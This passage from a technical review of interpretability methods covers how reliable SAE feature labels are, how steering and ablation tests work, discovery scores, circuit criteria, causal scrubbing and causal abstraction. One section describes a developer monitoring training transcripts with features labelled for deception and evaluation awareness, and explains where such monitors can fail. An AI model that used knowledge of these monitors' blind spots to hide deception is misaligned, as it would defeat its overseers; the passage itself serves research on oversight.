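which compares lasting differences between features with changes in the same feature's score. A value near 1 means that features keep their scores when the procedure changes, and they treat anything below 0.5 as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when there is no consistency at all. The table gives the value for Pythia first and Apertus second.

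| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of active texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

A feature's detection score is stable when someone rephrases the label or uses a different model to write it, but not when the texts that activate the feature change. The ten best-labelled features on one random draw of texts overlapped with the ten best on another no more than chance would predict. The average detection score on Pythia ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of texts, so the average did not show that the ranking of features had changed.

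Some of the variation between collections may be legitimate, because a feature for programming terms should behave differently on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues also found poor agreement between two collections of general web text, where that explanation is weak. A low ICC can also arise when most features have similar scores, because there are then few lasting differences between them to detect. Even so, a ranking that changes with the text sampled is a poor basis for choosing features.

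Fuzzing did badly throughout, even when only the label's wording changed. Heap and colleagues used it as the main measure in their random-network study, though they averaged over 100 features and found a similar pattern with detection.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall et al., 2026) describes a classifier for AI-written text whose decisions people can inspect. Its filtered version keeps only features whose labels scored above 0.7. To score a label, the researchers sort documents into bands by how strongly they activate the feature, with a separate band for documents that don't activate it. A judge guesses each document's band from the label, and the score is the rank correlation between the guessed and actual bands. Unlike many earlier tests, this covers weak activations as well as strong ones. But the researchers validated each label on only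 50 documents. With so few, sampling alone gives a correlation of 0.7 a standard error of roughly 0.07, so a feature near the cut-off could pass on one set of documents and fail on another.

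## Does a feature's label predict what happens when the feature is changed?

A feature can be active whenever a text mentions Paris and still have no influence on what the model writes about Paris. Its activity shows only that the information is present at that point in the network. The model uses the feature only if later layers respond to the direction it adds to the residual stream, but they may rely on a different direction that carries the same information.

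*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers that are always equal, $(X, X)$, and the output is the second number. The first number predicts the output perfectly on ordinary inputs, so a fitted line implies that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1. Raising it actually has no effect, because the output depends only on the second number. Testing more ordinary inputs would not reveal this, since the two numbers differ only when somebody changes one of them.

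Researchers can change a feature in either direction. Ablation shows what the model loses without the feature, and steering shows what appears in the output when the feature is stronger than usual. If $d_j$ is the feature's decoder direction, $z_j$ its normal activation and $z'_j$ the new one, both edits have the form

$$h' = h + (z'_j - z_j)\,d_j$$

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that this form keeps the SAE's reconstruction error. Replacing $h$ with the SAE's edited reconstruction would also remove that error, so the measured effect would combine the effects of removing the error and changing the feature.

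Ablating a feature and steering it can give different results if another feature has the same function, or if the feature matters only in combination with others. Noising and denoising can differ for the same reasons.

In early checks of SAE labels, researchers used steering and relied on their own judgement. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an earlier check on Claude 3 Sonnet, which began producing text about the Golden Gate Bridge when researchers amplified a feature that fired on the bridge's name. Such examples show that some labels predict the effects of changing a feature, but they don't measure how many labels do.

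### Neuron labels under intervention

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the labels GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8, among the top 0.6%. These labels were mediocre even as descriptions of inputs. The neurons were active on 64% of the test strings that fitted their labels, and the labels fitted only 50% of the strings that activated the neurons.

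For the intervention test, the researchers used prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and "The year after 2000 is". If a group of neurons carries the year, copying their values from the second prompt into the first should make the model answer "2001". The researchers built similar tasks for other numbers, verbs, times and locations. They swapped growing shares of the neurons, starting with those most confidently labeled with the concept. On most tasks this worked about as well as swapping randomly chosen neurons, and only the labels about numbers did better.

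The swaps worked far better when Huang and colleagues chose neurons a third way, by directly measuring their activity on the relevant words. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect. Activity therefore helped predict effects in this experiment, and some of the failure came from labels that described the activity badly. The researchers also found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, which is unsurprising if the network spreads each concept over many neurons.

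### Labels written from effects

SAE features are meant to capture a concept in a single unit, so their labels should better predict what happens when the features are changed. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compared three sources of labels for them. In MaxAct, the usual method, a language model labels a feature after reading texts that activate it. VocabProj uses the tokens that the feature's direction promotes when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. TokenChange amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose logits change most.

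Each label then faced two tests. In the input test, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature was more active, on average, on the first five. The output test had three steps:

1. Amplify the feature at four strengths while the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think". This gives 12 texts.
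2. Do the same with two other features chosen at random.
3. Show a judge the label and the three sets of texts, and ask which set the label describes.

Random guessing would succeed a third of the time. The researchers set the strengths so that all three features changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount. Otherwise, one set might stand out only because its feature had changed those probabilities more.

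Labels from activating texts (MaxAct) did best on the input test for every model and type of feature, but worst on the output test. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge chose correctly 49.2% of the time with MaxAct labels, 54.9% with TokenChange and 56.5% with VocabProj, each with a margin of error of 2.2 points. These figures overstate how often the judge recognised a feature from its label, because they include lucky guesses. If the judge recognised a share $p$ of the features and guessed on the rest, its success rate would be $p + (1-p)/3$, which makes $p$ about 24% for MaxAct and 35% for VocabProj. Labels that combined all three kinds of evidence did better on both tests than labels from any one kind.

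Input and output labels can differ even when both are right. One feature was active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it moved the model's output toward the concept of war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither does alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the MaxAct and VocabProj labels of 100 features by hand, using only labels that had passed both tests. They judged 41% of the pairs similar. In 23% the labels described complementary aspects, in another 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label, and in 13% the two had no clear relation. A single phrase would therefore leave something out for many features.

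### Choosing features that steer

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both sides of a feature with numbers instead of phrases. Let $\ell$ be the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most, and $T$ the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly. The input score is the share of $T$ that also appears in $\ell$:

$$S_{\text{in}}=\frac{|T\cap\ell|}{|T|}$$

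For the output score, the researchers gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplified the feature strongly. They took whichever token in $\ell$ the model then ranked highest, and combined its probability $p$ with its rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens:

$$P=\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)p,\qquad S_{\text{out}}=P_{\text{steered}}-P_{\text{normal}}$$

A feature whose promoted tokens were spellings of "hair" had an output score of 0.808 and an input score of 0. Amplifying it moderately made the model continue "She saw" with a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Another feature fired on "primary" and promoted spellings of the same word. Its input score was 0.822, but its output score was 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" repeatedly.

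Later layers seem to treat the second feature as a sign that the current word is "primary", so the model produces "school", a natural next word. The label "primary" correctly describes the feature's input and helps to explain its effect, but it doesn't name the word that the feature makes the model produce. A low output score therefore means that a feature doesn't directly promote its own tokens, though the model may still use the feature in other ways.

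Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third of the layers, and both scores were low in between. Few features scored highly on both.

Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 roughly doubled the average number of promoted tokens in the steered texts, from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Keeping random subsets of the same size did not significantly increase the average. Some improvement was to be expected, because the output score and the measure of success both depend on the same 20 tokens after the same kind of edit.

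AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text for the presence of the concept, fluency and instruction-following, provided a more independent test. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the SAE's combined rating from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues claim a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their results with the lower ratings that AxBench had published for SAEs. The filter also removes every concept whose feature scores below 0.1, while the published ratings of other methods cover the full set. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored above 1.07.

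### What discovery scores identify

Researchers who want to change a behaviour often search for features whose activity goes with it. They rank features by a discovery score, such as a correlation, a difference between group averages or a coefficient in a linear probe (a simple classifier or regression fitted to activations). Guo and colleagues asked whether such scores determine what an edit will do. If $H$ is the activation, $F(H)$ the output of interest and $\Delta(H)$ the edit, then the edit's effect is approximately

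$$\alpha(\Delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla F$ gives the change in output per small step in each direction. If the output rises by 0.05 per unit along a feature's direction and ablation removes 4 units, the predicted change is −0.2.

They prove that discovery scores do not, in general, determine $\alpha$. One can add to any network's output a term that depends only on directions in which the observed activations never vary. The network's output on every observed prompt and all the discovery scores stay the same, but the effect of an edit along those directions can now be any number, positive or negative. In their data, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed variation, partly because each group contained at most eleven prompts, whose activations can vary in at most ten directions.

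The proof leaves open how far a prediction from a probe will miss in practice. Guo and colleagues write the predicted change as $\rho$ and split the miss exactly:

$$\rho-\alpha = s + c - e$$

The term $s$ arises when the output responds nonlinearly to the feature, so a slope fitted across prompts differs from the average local slope. The term $c$ arises when the probe's estimate of the feature's influence includes the influence of other things that vary with it, as in the $(X,X)$ example. For ablations, $e$ reflects any tendency of the model to be more sensitive on prompts where the edit is larger, but it is zero for steering by a fixed amount.

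Guo and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming capitals and subtracting numbers. For features picked by one discovery method, the median effect of a small step was only 2.8 to 4.6% of what the probe implied. Gradients predicted the sign of an ablation's effect in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for the probe. The researchers counted a prediction of zero as an error, and many of the features never fired at the one token position that the probe read, so the probe's low figures don't mean that it usually predicted the opposite sign.

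Across 28 combinations of model and task, gradients identified the candidate feature with the largest steering effect 16 times, the discovery score three times and the probe coefficient once. In one example, chosen after the main analysis, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature with the best discovery score barely changed that probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the edit was only a quarter as large.

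Discovery scores identify features associated with a behaviour, so they are useful for listing candidates. The size and sign of a feature's effect have to come from gradients or an intervention. Gradient-based predictions remained accurate when steering was about as strong as the feature's highest natural activation, but at five times that strength most were off by more than half.

To predict steering effects, the gradients must also come from the language model itself. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained a separate sentiment classifier on SAE features from GPT-2 small and used three methods to estimate each feature's importance to that classifier. The three sets of estimates agreed with one another (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80), but their correlations with the size of the features' steering effects in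 GPT-2 were below 0.3, and they did not reliably predict the direction of those effects.

### Features that pass one test and fail the other

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied a small network whose true features were all known. The network was trained to represent 32 artificial features in 8 dimensions, with each feature absent from 95% of inputs, and it learned only the 22 most important. Bal then trained two SAEs on the network's activations, each with 128 features. One allowed 4 SAE features to be active at once and recovered the true features well. The other, a deliberately poor one, allowed 13.

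For each of the 22 true features, Bal found the SAE feature whose decoder direction had the highest cosine similarity, ignoring the sign. A cosine of at least 0.90 counted as a recovery. This is like labelling an SAE feature "Paris" because its direction resembles a known direction for Paris. Three further measurements checked the match:

- The fired fraction is the share of inputs containing only the true feature on which the SAE feature is active, out of 500.
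- Ablation specificity is the drop in the true feature's output when the SAE feature is set to zero, divided by the average change in all the other outputs.
- Steering specificity is the corresponding ratio when the SAE feature is forced on and the true feature is absent from the input.

In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features (77%) never fired when their true feature was present, compared with 2 of the 22 in the good SAE. Bal says that anyone who monitored or ablated these features might be acting on noise, because the features are unrelated to their labels.

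Bal's abstract describes the 77% as a share of features that passed the 0.90 bar, but the main text identifies only one of the 17 as above it, at 0.92. Most of the others were poor matches, chosen only because there were no better ones. When Bal retrained both SAEs with a fully repeatable procedure, the poor one recovered 18 of the 22 features, and 3 of those 18 (17%) never fired. In the good one, 2 of 22 never fired, as before. Bal attributes the change to training that settled on different weights. But the poor design's recovery rate rose from about 11% to 82%, which makes it hard to say what is typical of it.

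In the second run, the SAE features that never fired had cosines between 0.986 and 0.9998, so even an almost perfect match in direction did not guarantee that a feature would fire. All five cases, two in the good SAE and three in the poor one, occurred because the SAE had learned one feature for a whole line in activation space that two true features shared by pointing in opposite directions. True features can share a line this way when they rarely occur together.

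Suppose an SAE feature has direction $d$, and the true features A and B lie along $d$ and $-d$. When A is present, the encoder computes a positive number and the SAE feature fires. When B is present, the number is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. Ablating the SAE feature then changes nothing, because it is already at zero. But forcing its activation to a negative value adds $-d$, the direction of B. In one of the five cases, the SAE feature fired on every input with A and had an ablation specificity of 535. For B, its ablation specificity was 0, but its steering specificity was 310. In the other four cases, the steering specificity was between 143 and 261, and ablation again had no effect.

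Bal therefore separates two kinds of validation. Read validation, which monitoring requires, shows that the SAE feature responds when the concept is present. Write validation, which steering requires, shows that changing the feature changes the concept. The table lists Bal's four levels of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
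| Cosine match | The direction lies along the concept's direction | Whether the feature ever fires for the concept | Lowest |
| Fired fraction | The feature fires when the concept is present | Whether it also fires for other things | Near zero |
| Ablation specificity | Removing the feature affects the concept and little else | What steering does, and whether the result holds on unfamiliar inputs | Moderate |
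| Steering specificity, with the correct sign | Pushing on the feature changes the concept and little else | Whether the feature fires for the concept | Moderate |

The five cases depend on how Bal assigned the labels. Someone who labelled the shared feature from the inputs that activate it would call it A, and that label would pass both tests. Bal could label it B because he ignored the sign of the cosine. Bal also steered with a negative activation, which this SAE never produces by itself. Bal showed that a direction can be good for steering even though the SAE feature attached to it is useless for monitoring.

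The audit is also small. The second run covered two SAEs, each trained once, and the tests presented true features one at a time. Bal then tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 small with 83 hand-written concepts. Only 7 matches met a lowered threshold of 0.5, and one of the 7 never fired. The median ablation specificity was 1.63, meaning that ablating a matched feature typically affected the intended concept less than twice as much as the others, compared with 133.8 for the good SAE in the artificial setting. One SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal warns against treating any of these rates as estimates for production models.

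### What a fair test controls for

Any large enough edit will change a model's output, so a steering result needs to be compared with other edits of equal size. Size can mean the length of the edit or the amount of disturbance it causes, and a random direction can match a feature on one measure but not the other. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared edits that caused equal disturbance. Lamsiyah and colleagues also ask for null edits, which run the whole procedure without changing the feature and show any effect of the procedure itself.

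Comparing a feature with random ones is still an easy test. A judge can match the label "sparrows" to texts about birds when the alternatives are about tax law and cookery, even if the feature promotes birds in general. Texts produced by steering with related features would be harder to tell apart, and might also show that the effect isn't specific to one feature. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features close to a probe's direction for a behaviour tend to steer about equally well, and that picking the ones with the best statistical scores is not the best way to choose among them.

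Fluency matters because a count of target words can make incoherent text look like a success. A text that repeats "hair" twenty times contains the word more often than a sensible sentence would. Arad and colleagues excluded strengths that produced more than three target tokens per text on average. They then chose the strength with the highest ratio of target tokens to perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to another model. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of its three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

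If every feature is tested at the same steering strength, a sound label might fail because its feature needs stronger steering, while another feature is already producing nonsense. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that features differ in how much steering they need for the same effect, and that the crowding of similar directions around a feature partly predicts the amount (rank correlation up to 0.546 in absolute value). On Qwen3-8B, crowding predicted whether a feature could steer at all, but not how much steering the responsive features needed. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary work at Anthropic in which a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer behaviour.

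Xie and Al-Moubayed scaled their edits to each feature's typical activation and used the smallest multiple that had a measurable effect without pushing too many outputs to an extreme. Testing several multiples is more informative, especially if some keep the feature within its natural range. An effect that appears only at ten times the highest natural activation is weak evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use. Even a well-controlled edit can change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

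### Labelled features in a developer's safety assessment

Developers already use labelled features to assess their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The SAE's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

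*Section 4b*, from the same notes, describes an automated system that periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged them using features labelled with concepts such as deception, distress and awareness of being evaluated. A claim that training did or did not produce deceptive behaviour would then depend partly on whether the "deception" features fire on deception.

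According to the notes, Anthropic used gradients to identify which features were causally important. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that this is a reasonable way to find features that affect an output, at least at natural strengths. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a further, direct test by ablation, in which Anthropic suppressed internal representations of being evaluated and looked for changes in behaviour.

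Neither test checks the wording of a label. A feature called "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" could strongly affect what the model does next but also fire on every apology. Using a feature to monitor transcripts requires read validation with difficult negatives, such as honest transcripts that discuss deception, because a feature that detects the topic of deception rather than deception itself would flag those too. Bal advises using SAE features in deployed systems only to select cases for closer review, and never triggering an automatic action solely because a feature is active or inactive.

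## How is the role of a circuit component tested?

When researchers label a component with a role in a task, they claim both that it matters to the behaviour and that it does the particular job the label describes. Ablation or patching can establish the first claim without establishing the second.

For example, the duplicate token heads in the IOI circuit look back from a repeated name to its first occurrence. When Wang and colleagues replaced what these heads pass to the S-inhibition heads with values from sentences containing three unrelated names, the logit difference fell, so the heads matter. But those sentences both change the names and remove the repetition, so the drop doesn't show whether the heads normally pass on the fact that a name is a repeat, the name itself, or the position of its first occurrence.

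To find out whether these heads pass on a name's position or the name itself, Wang and colleagues patched them together with the induction heads, using sentences that changed either the position or the name. Changing the position reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. These results are evidence that the heads mainly pass on a position.

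### Criteria for a whole circuit

A component's role is its place in a circuit, so researchers also test whether they have found the right circuit. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the proposed circuit, and $F(X)$ the average logit difference after ablating every component outside $X$. The table gives five criteria, in which $\setminus$ means "without" and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate component ablated.

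| Criterion | Formula | The circuit passes if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\lvert F(M)-F(C)\rvert$ | small |
| Completeness | $\lvert F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\rvert$ | small for every subset $K$ of the circuit |
| Minimality | $\lvert F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)\rvert$ | large for some $K$, for each component $v$ |
| Sufficiency | $\dfrac{F(C)-F(\varnothing)}{F(M)-F(\varnothing)}$ | close to 1 |
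| Necessity | $\dfrac{F(M)-F(M\setminus C)}{F(M)-F(\varnothing)}$ | close to 1 |

The first three rows come from Wang and colleagues. The last two follow *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), which calls them "faithfulness" and "kill". Many researchers now use "faithfulness" for the ratio in the fourth row.

Suppose a network has two heads, A and B, either of which can do a task alone, and a third head, D, that does nothing. The logit difference is 4 when A or B is working and 0 otherwise.

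| Proposed circuit | Sufficiency | Necessity | Largest completeness gap | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| A, B and D | 1 | 1 | 0 | no, because of D |

The circuit with only A is perfectly faithful, but its necessity is 0 because B takes over when A is missing. The completeness test also shows that the circuit omits B. With A removed, the circuit is empty and scores 0, while the full model still scores 4. If the task needed both heads, A alone would have a sufficiency of 0 and a necessity of 1.

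Measuring necessity tests completeness for only one choice of $K$, the whole circuit. The completeness gap is then $\lvert F(\varnothing)-F(M\setminus C)\rvert$, which is zero exactly when necessity is 1. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) calls a circuit "complete" in this weaker sense if removing it does as much damage as removing every relevant component. This condition is much easier to check than one on every subset of the circuit.

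The IOI circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads found only small completeness gaps, but a search for the worst subsets found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference of 3.56. Every head passed the minimality test, though the threshold was only 1% of the model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the simpler circuit, even though random subsets were enough to show that it was incomplete.

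Tests of necessity can also give misleading results when a network has backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching the backup name movers in GPT-2 reduced the logit difference by 0.74, while patching the name movers reduced it by only 0.14. The backups appear more important than the name movers, contrary to their accepted roles, because they compensate when the name movers are patched. The researchers compare this to two children throwing stones at a bottle. The first stone breaks it, but the second would have broken it otherwise. To prevent such compensation, they hold some later components at their normal values during the patch. Averaged over many choices of which components to hold, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

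A small part of a circuit can be necessary without being sufficient. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) examines the circuits that four models use to represent whether something is alive. It ranks the edges by edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge. Patching the top 20 edges cut faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, although the circuits that could do the task on their own were often large.

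Necessity, like a steering result, needs a control. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare the circuit with a random set of the same size and mix of component types:

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{accuracy without the random set}-\text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}$$

If a model scores 90% normally, 80% without the random set and 35% without the circuit, the necessity is 0.5.

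Even a circuit that passes this test may not be specific to its task. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks from five models and measured how much more performance on a task fell when they removed its own circuit than when they removed another task's. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with another method. It was 27 to 29 points for circuits made of individual MLP neurons, but few of those neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next. Vaidyanathan and colleagues score specificity by subtracting the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. A circuit scores 0.3 if removing it eliminates 90% of performance on its own task and 60% on the others.

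None of these criteria depends on the components' names, so swapping the labels "name mover" and "induction" would leave every score unchanged. To test a label, researchers have to use it to predict what happens when particular information changes.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns a complete explanation into testable predictions. The researchers write the explanation as a graph of simple operations and match each operation to a part of the network. If the explanation is right, they can replace a part's activation with its activation on any other input for which the matching operation gives the same result, without changing the behavior being explained. Activations that the explanation treats as irrelevant can come from any input.

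In one of their examples, a network receives three numbers and judges whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results with "or". The third number and a part called C are supposed to be irrelevant. A test on the input (5, 6, 7) could go as follows, with some numbers added for illustration:

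1. The "or" is true for (5, 6, 7). Choose another input for which it is also true, say (8, 0, 4).
2. The first number in (8, 0, 4) is greater than 3. Choose another input with this property, say (4, 1, 9), and use its first number to compute A.
3. The second number in (8, 0, 4) is not greater than 3. Choose another input like this, say (1, 2, 6), and use its second number to compute B.
4. Take everything supposedly irrelevant from random inputs, including C's activation and the other numbers that reach A and B.
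5. Run D on the results and compare the final output with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).
6. Repeat this for many inputs and average the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are.

If the hypothesis is correct, the network still outputs "true" after these swaps. A network that outputs "true" only when both numbers are greater than 3 would change its output from "true" to "false".

The result is the share of performance that survives:

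$$\text{recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{normal}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{normal}}$ is the network's ordinary loss and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ its loss when the right answers are in random order.

Redwood Research tested an explanation of a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. According to the explanation, two heads check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The explanation recovered 88% of performance when it included details of how the first two heads do this, 84% with details only for the third head, and 72% with both sets of details. More specific explanations permit more swaps, so they have more chances to fail.

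The familiar account of induction heads, in which a head matches the current token with an earlier copy, did much worse. In a two-layer model, it recovered only 35% of performance on text where induction is likely to help. An expanded account, in which the head compares three consecutive tokens instead of one and receives information by several more routes, recovered 86%. The simple mechanism people associated with the label "induction head" left out most of what made the head useful, although the label itself was not wrong.

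The result of causal scrubbing depends only on which inputs an explanation treats as equivalent. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which one a component detects. An explanation can also look better if it leaves out a component that lowers the model's score for the right answer, such as the negative name movers in the indirect object identification (IOI) task.

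Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that the main result was negative and that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy examples. The group stopped working on interpretability partly for this reason. A commenter replied that the method had confirmed explanations of several very small models. Shlegeris also suggested that few researchers adopted the method because it made their explanations look bad.

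### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal scrubbing uses swaps that should leave the output unchanged, while causal abstraction uses swaps that should change it to a specific new value. To test for causal abstraction, researchers propose a high-level algorithm, map its variables to parts of the network, and make the same swap in the algorithm and the network. If the two outputs agree across many swaps, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

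The Stanford AI Lab explains this with a network that adds three numbers. The proposed algorithm computes $S_1=x_1+x_2$, keeps the third number as $w$, and then outputs $S_1+w$. The hypothesis is that part L3 of the network stores $S_1$.

For the input [1, 3, 5], $S_1$ is 4 and the output is 9. For [4, 5, 6], $S_1$ is 9 and the output is 15. If the researcher runs the algorithm on [1, 3, 5] but sets $S_1$ to its value from [4, 5, 6], the output is 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher then runs the network on [1, 3, 5] while copying in L3's activation from its run on [4, 5, 6]. This is called an interchange intervention. If the hypothesis is correct, the network will also output 14.

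Other hypotheses about L3 predict other outputs. The table adds a second swap, which takes L3's activation from [2, 8, 4].

| What L3 stores | Output with L3 from [4, 5, 6] | Output with L3 from [2, 8, 4] |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2$ | 14 | 15 |
| $x_1$ only | 12 | 10 |
| $x_2+x_3$ | 12 | 13 |
| $x_3$ only | 10 | 8 |
| The total | 15 | 14 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 | 9 |

Ablating L3 could show that it matters but could not distinguish between the candidates in the first five rows. A single swap rules out most of the alternatives to $x_1+x_2$, but an output of 12 would leave two candidates, and the second swap would decide between them.

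Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If $b$ is the base input, $s$ the source of the swapped value, and $D$ the set of tested pairs, then

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)=H_{X\leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

$N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on $b$ when the activations of part $L$ are taken from its run on $s$, and $H_{X\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output on $b$ when the value of variable $X$ is taken from its run on $s$. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still have a low IIA, because it may add the three numbers in a different way from the algorithm. Geiger (2025) describes most of the methods in this field, including activation patching, circuit analysis and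 causal scrubbing, in terms of causal abstraction.

The difficulty is choosing the map. A variable may be spread over many neurons, and there are far too many combinations to try. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the map instead. It looks for directions in a layer's activations such that swapping the activation only along those directions has the effect the algorithm predicts. For a single direction $d$ of length one, the swap is

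$$h'=h_b+\big(d\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,d$$

DAS starts with random directions at right angles to one another and adjusts them to increase agreement with the algorithm. The network's weights don't change.

Suppose the addition network stores $S_1$ along (0.6, 0.8) and $w$ along (−0.8, 0.6) in the same two neurons. For [1, 3, 5] the neurons hold (−1.6, 6.2), and for [4, 5, 6] they hold (0.6, 10.8). Copying only the first neuron's value from the second run into the first gives an output of 8.56, and copying only the second neuron's value gives 15.44. Neither matches the predicted 14, so a researcher who tested single neurons would conclude that the network has no variable $S_1$. Copying only the component along (0.6, 0.8) changes the neurons to (1.4, 10.2), so $S_1$ becomes 9, $w$ stays at 5 and the output is 14.

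Because DAS trains the map to make the algorithm fit, a good score is convincing only on pairs left out of training. The map also has to be simple, since an unrestricted map can make almost any algorithm fit.

### Checking every step

Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction both judge an explanation by the network's final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* that the intermediate steps need checking as well. They divide the network into stages $t_1, t_2, \dots$ and the explanation into the same number of steps $h_1, h_2, \dots$. For each stage, the analyst must also supply a translation $\alpha_i$ from activations to the symbols that the explanation uses, and a translation $\gamma_i$ from symbols back to activations.

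They then propose four axioms, each of which requires two things to agree on nearly all inputs.

| Axiom | First thing compared | Second thing compared |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Symbols read from the network after stage $i$ | Symbols from running the explanation's first $i$ steps on the input |
| Component equivalence | Symbols read from the network after stage $i$ | Symbols from applying step $i$ to the network's own state after stage $i-1$ |
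| Prefix replaceability | The network's normal output | Its output when the first $i$ steps replace the first $i$ stages |
| Component replaceability | The network's normal output | Its output when step $i$ replaces stage $i$ alone |

In symbols, prefix equivalence is

$$\Pr_x\big[\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x))=h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))\big]\ge 1-\epsilon$$

where $t_{\le i}$ means the first $i$ stages and $\epsilon$ is the error rate. The prefix axioms matter because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, the whole chain goes wrong somewhere on about 40%.

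Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer they had trained on 2-SAT. A 2-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "$x_0$ or not $x_1$", and the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all the clauses. Their problems had ten clauses and up to five variables, so each had at most 32 possible assignments. The network answered 99.76% of problems correctly.

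According to one explanation of a network that judges whether formulas are satisfiable, the first layer parses the formula and stores each clause at the position of its second variable. In the second layer, 34 neurons test the formula against various assignments. If any of these neurons is strongly active, the network answers "satisfiable".

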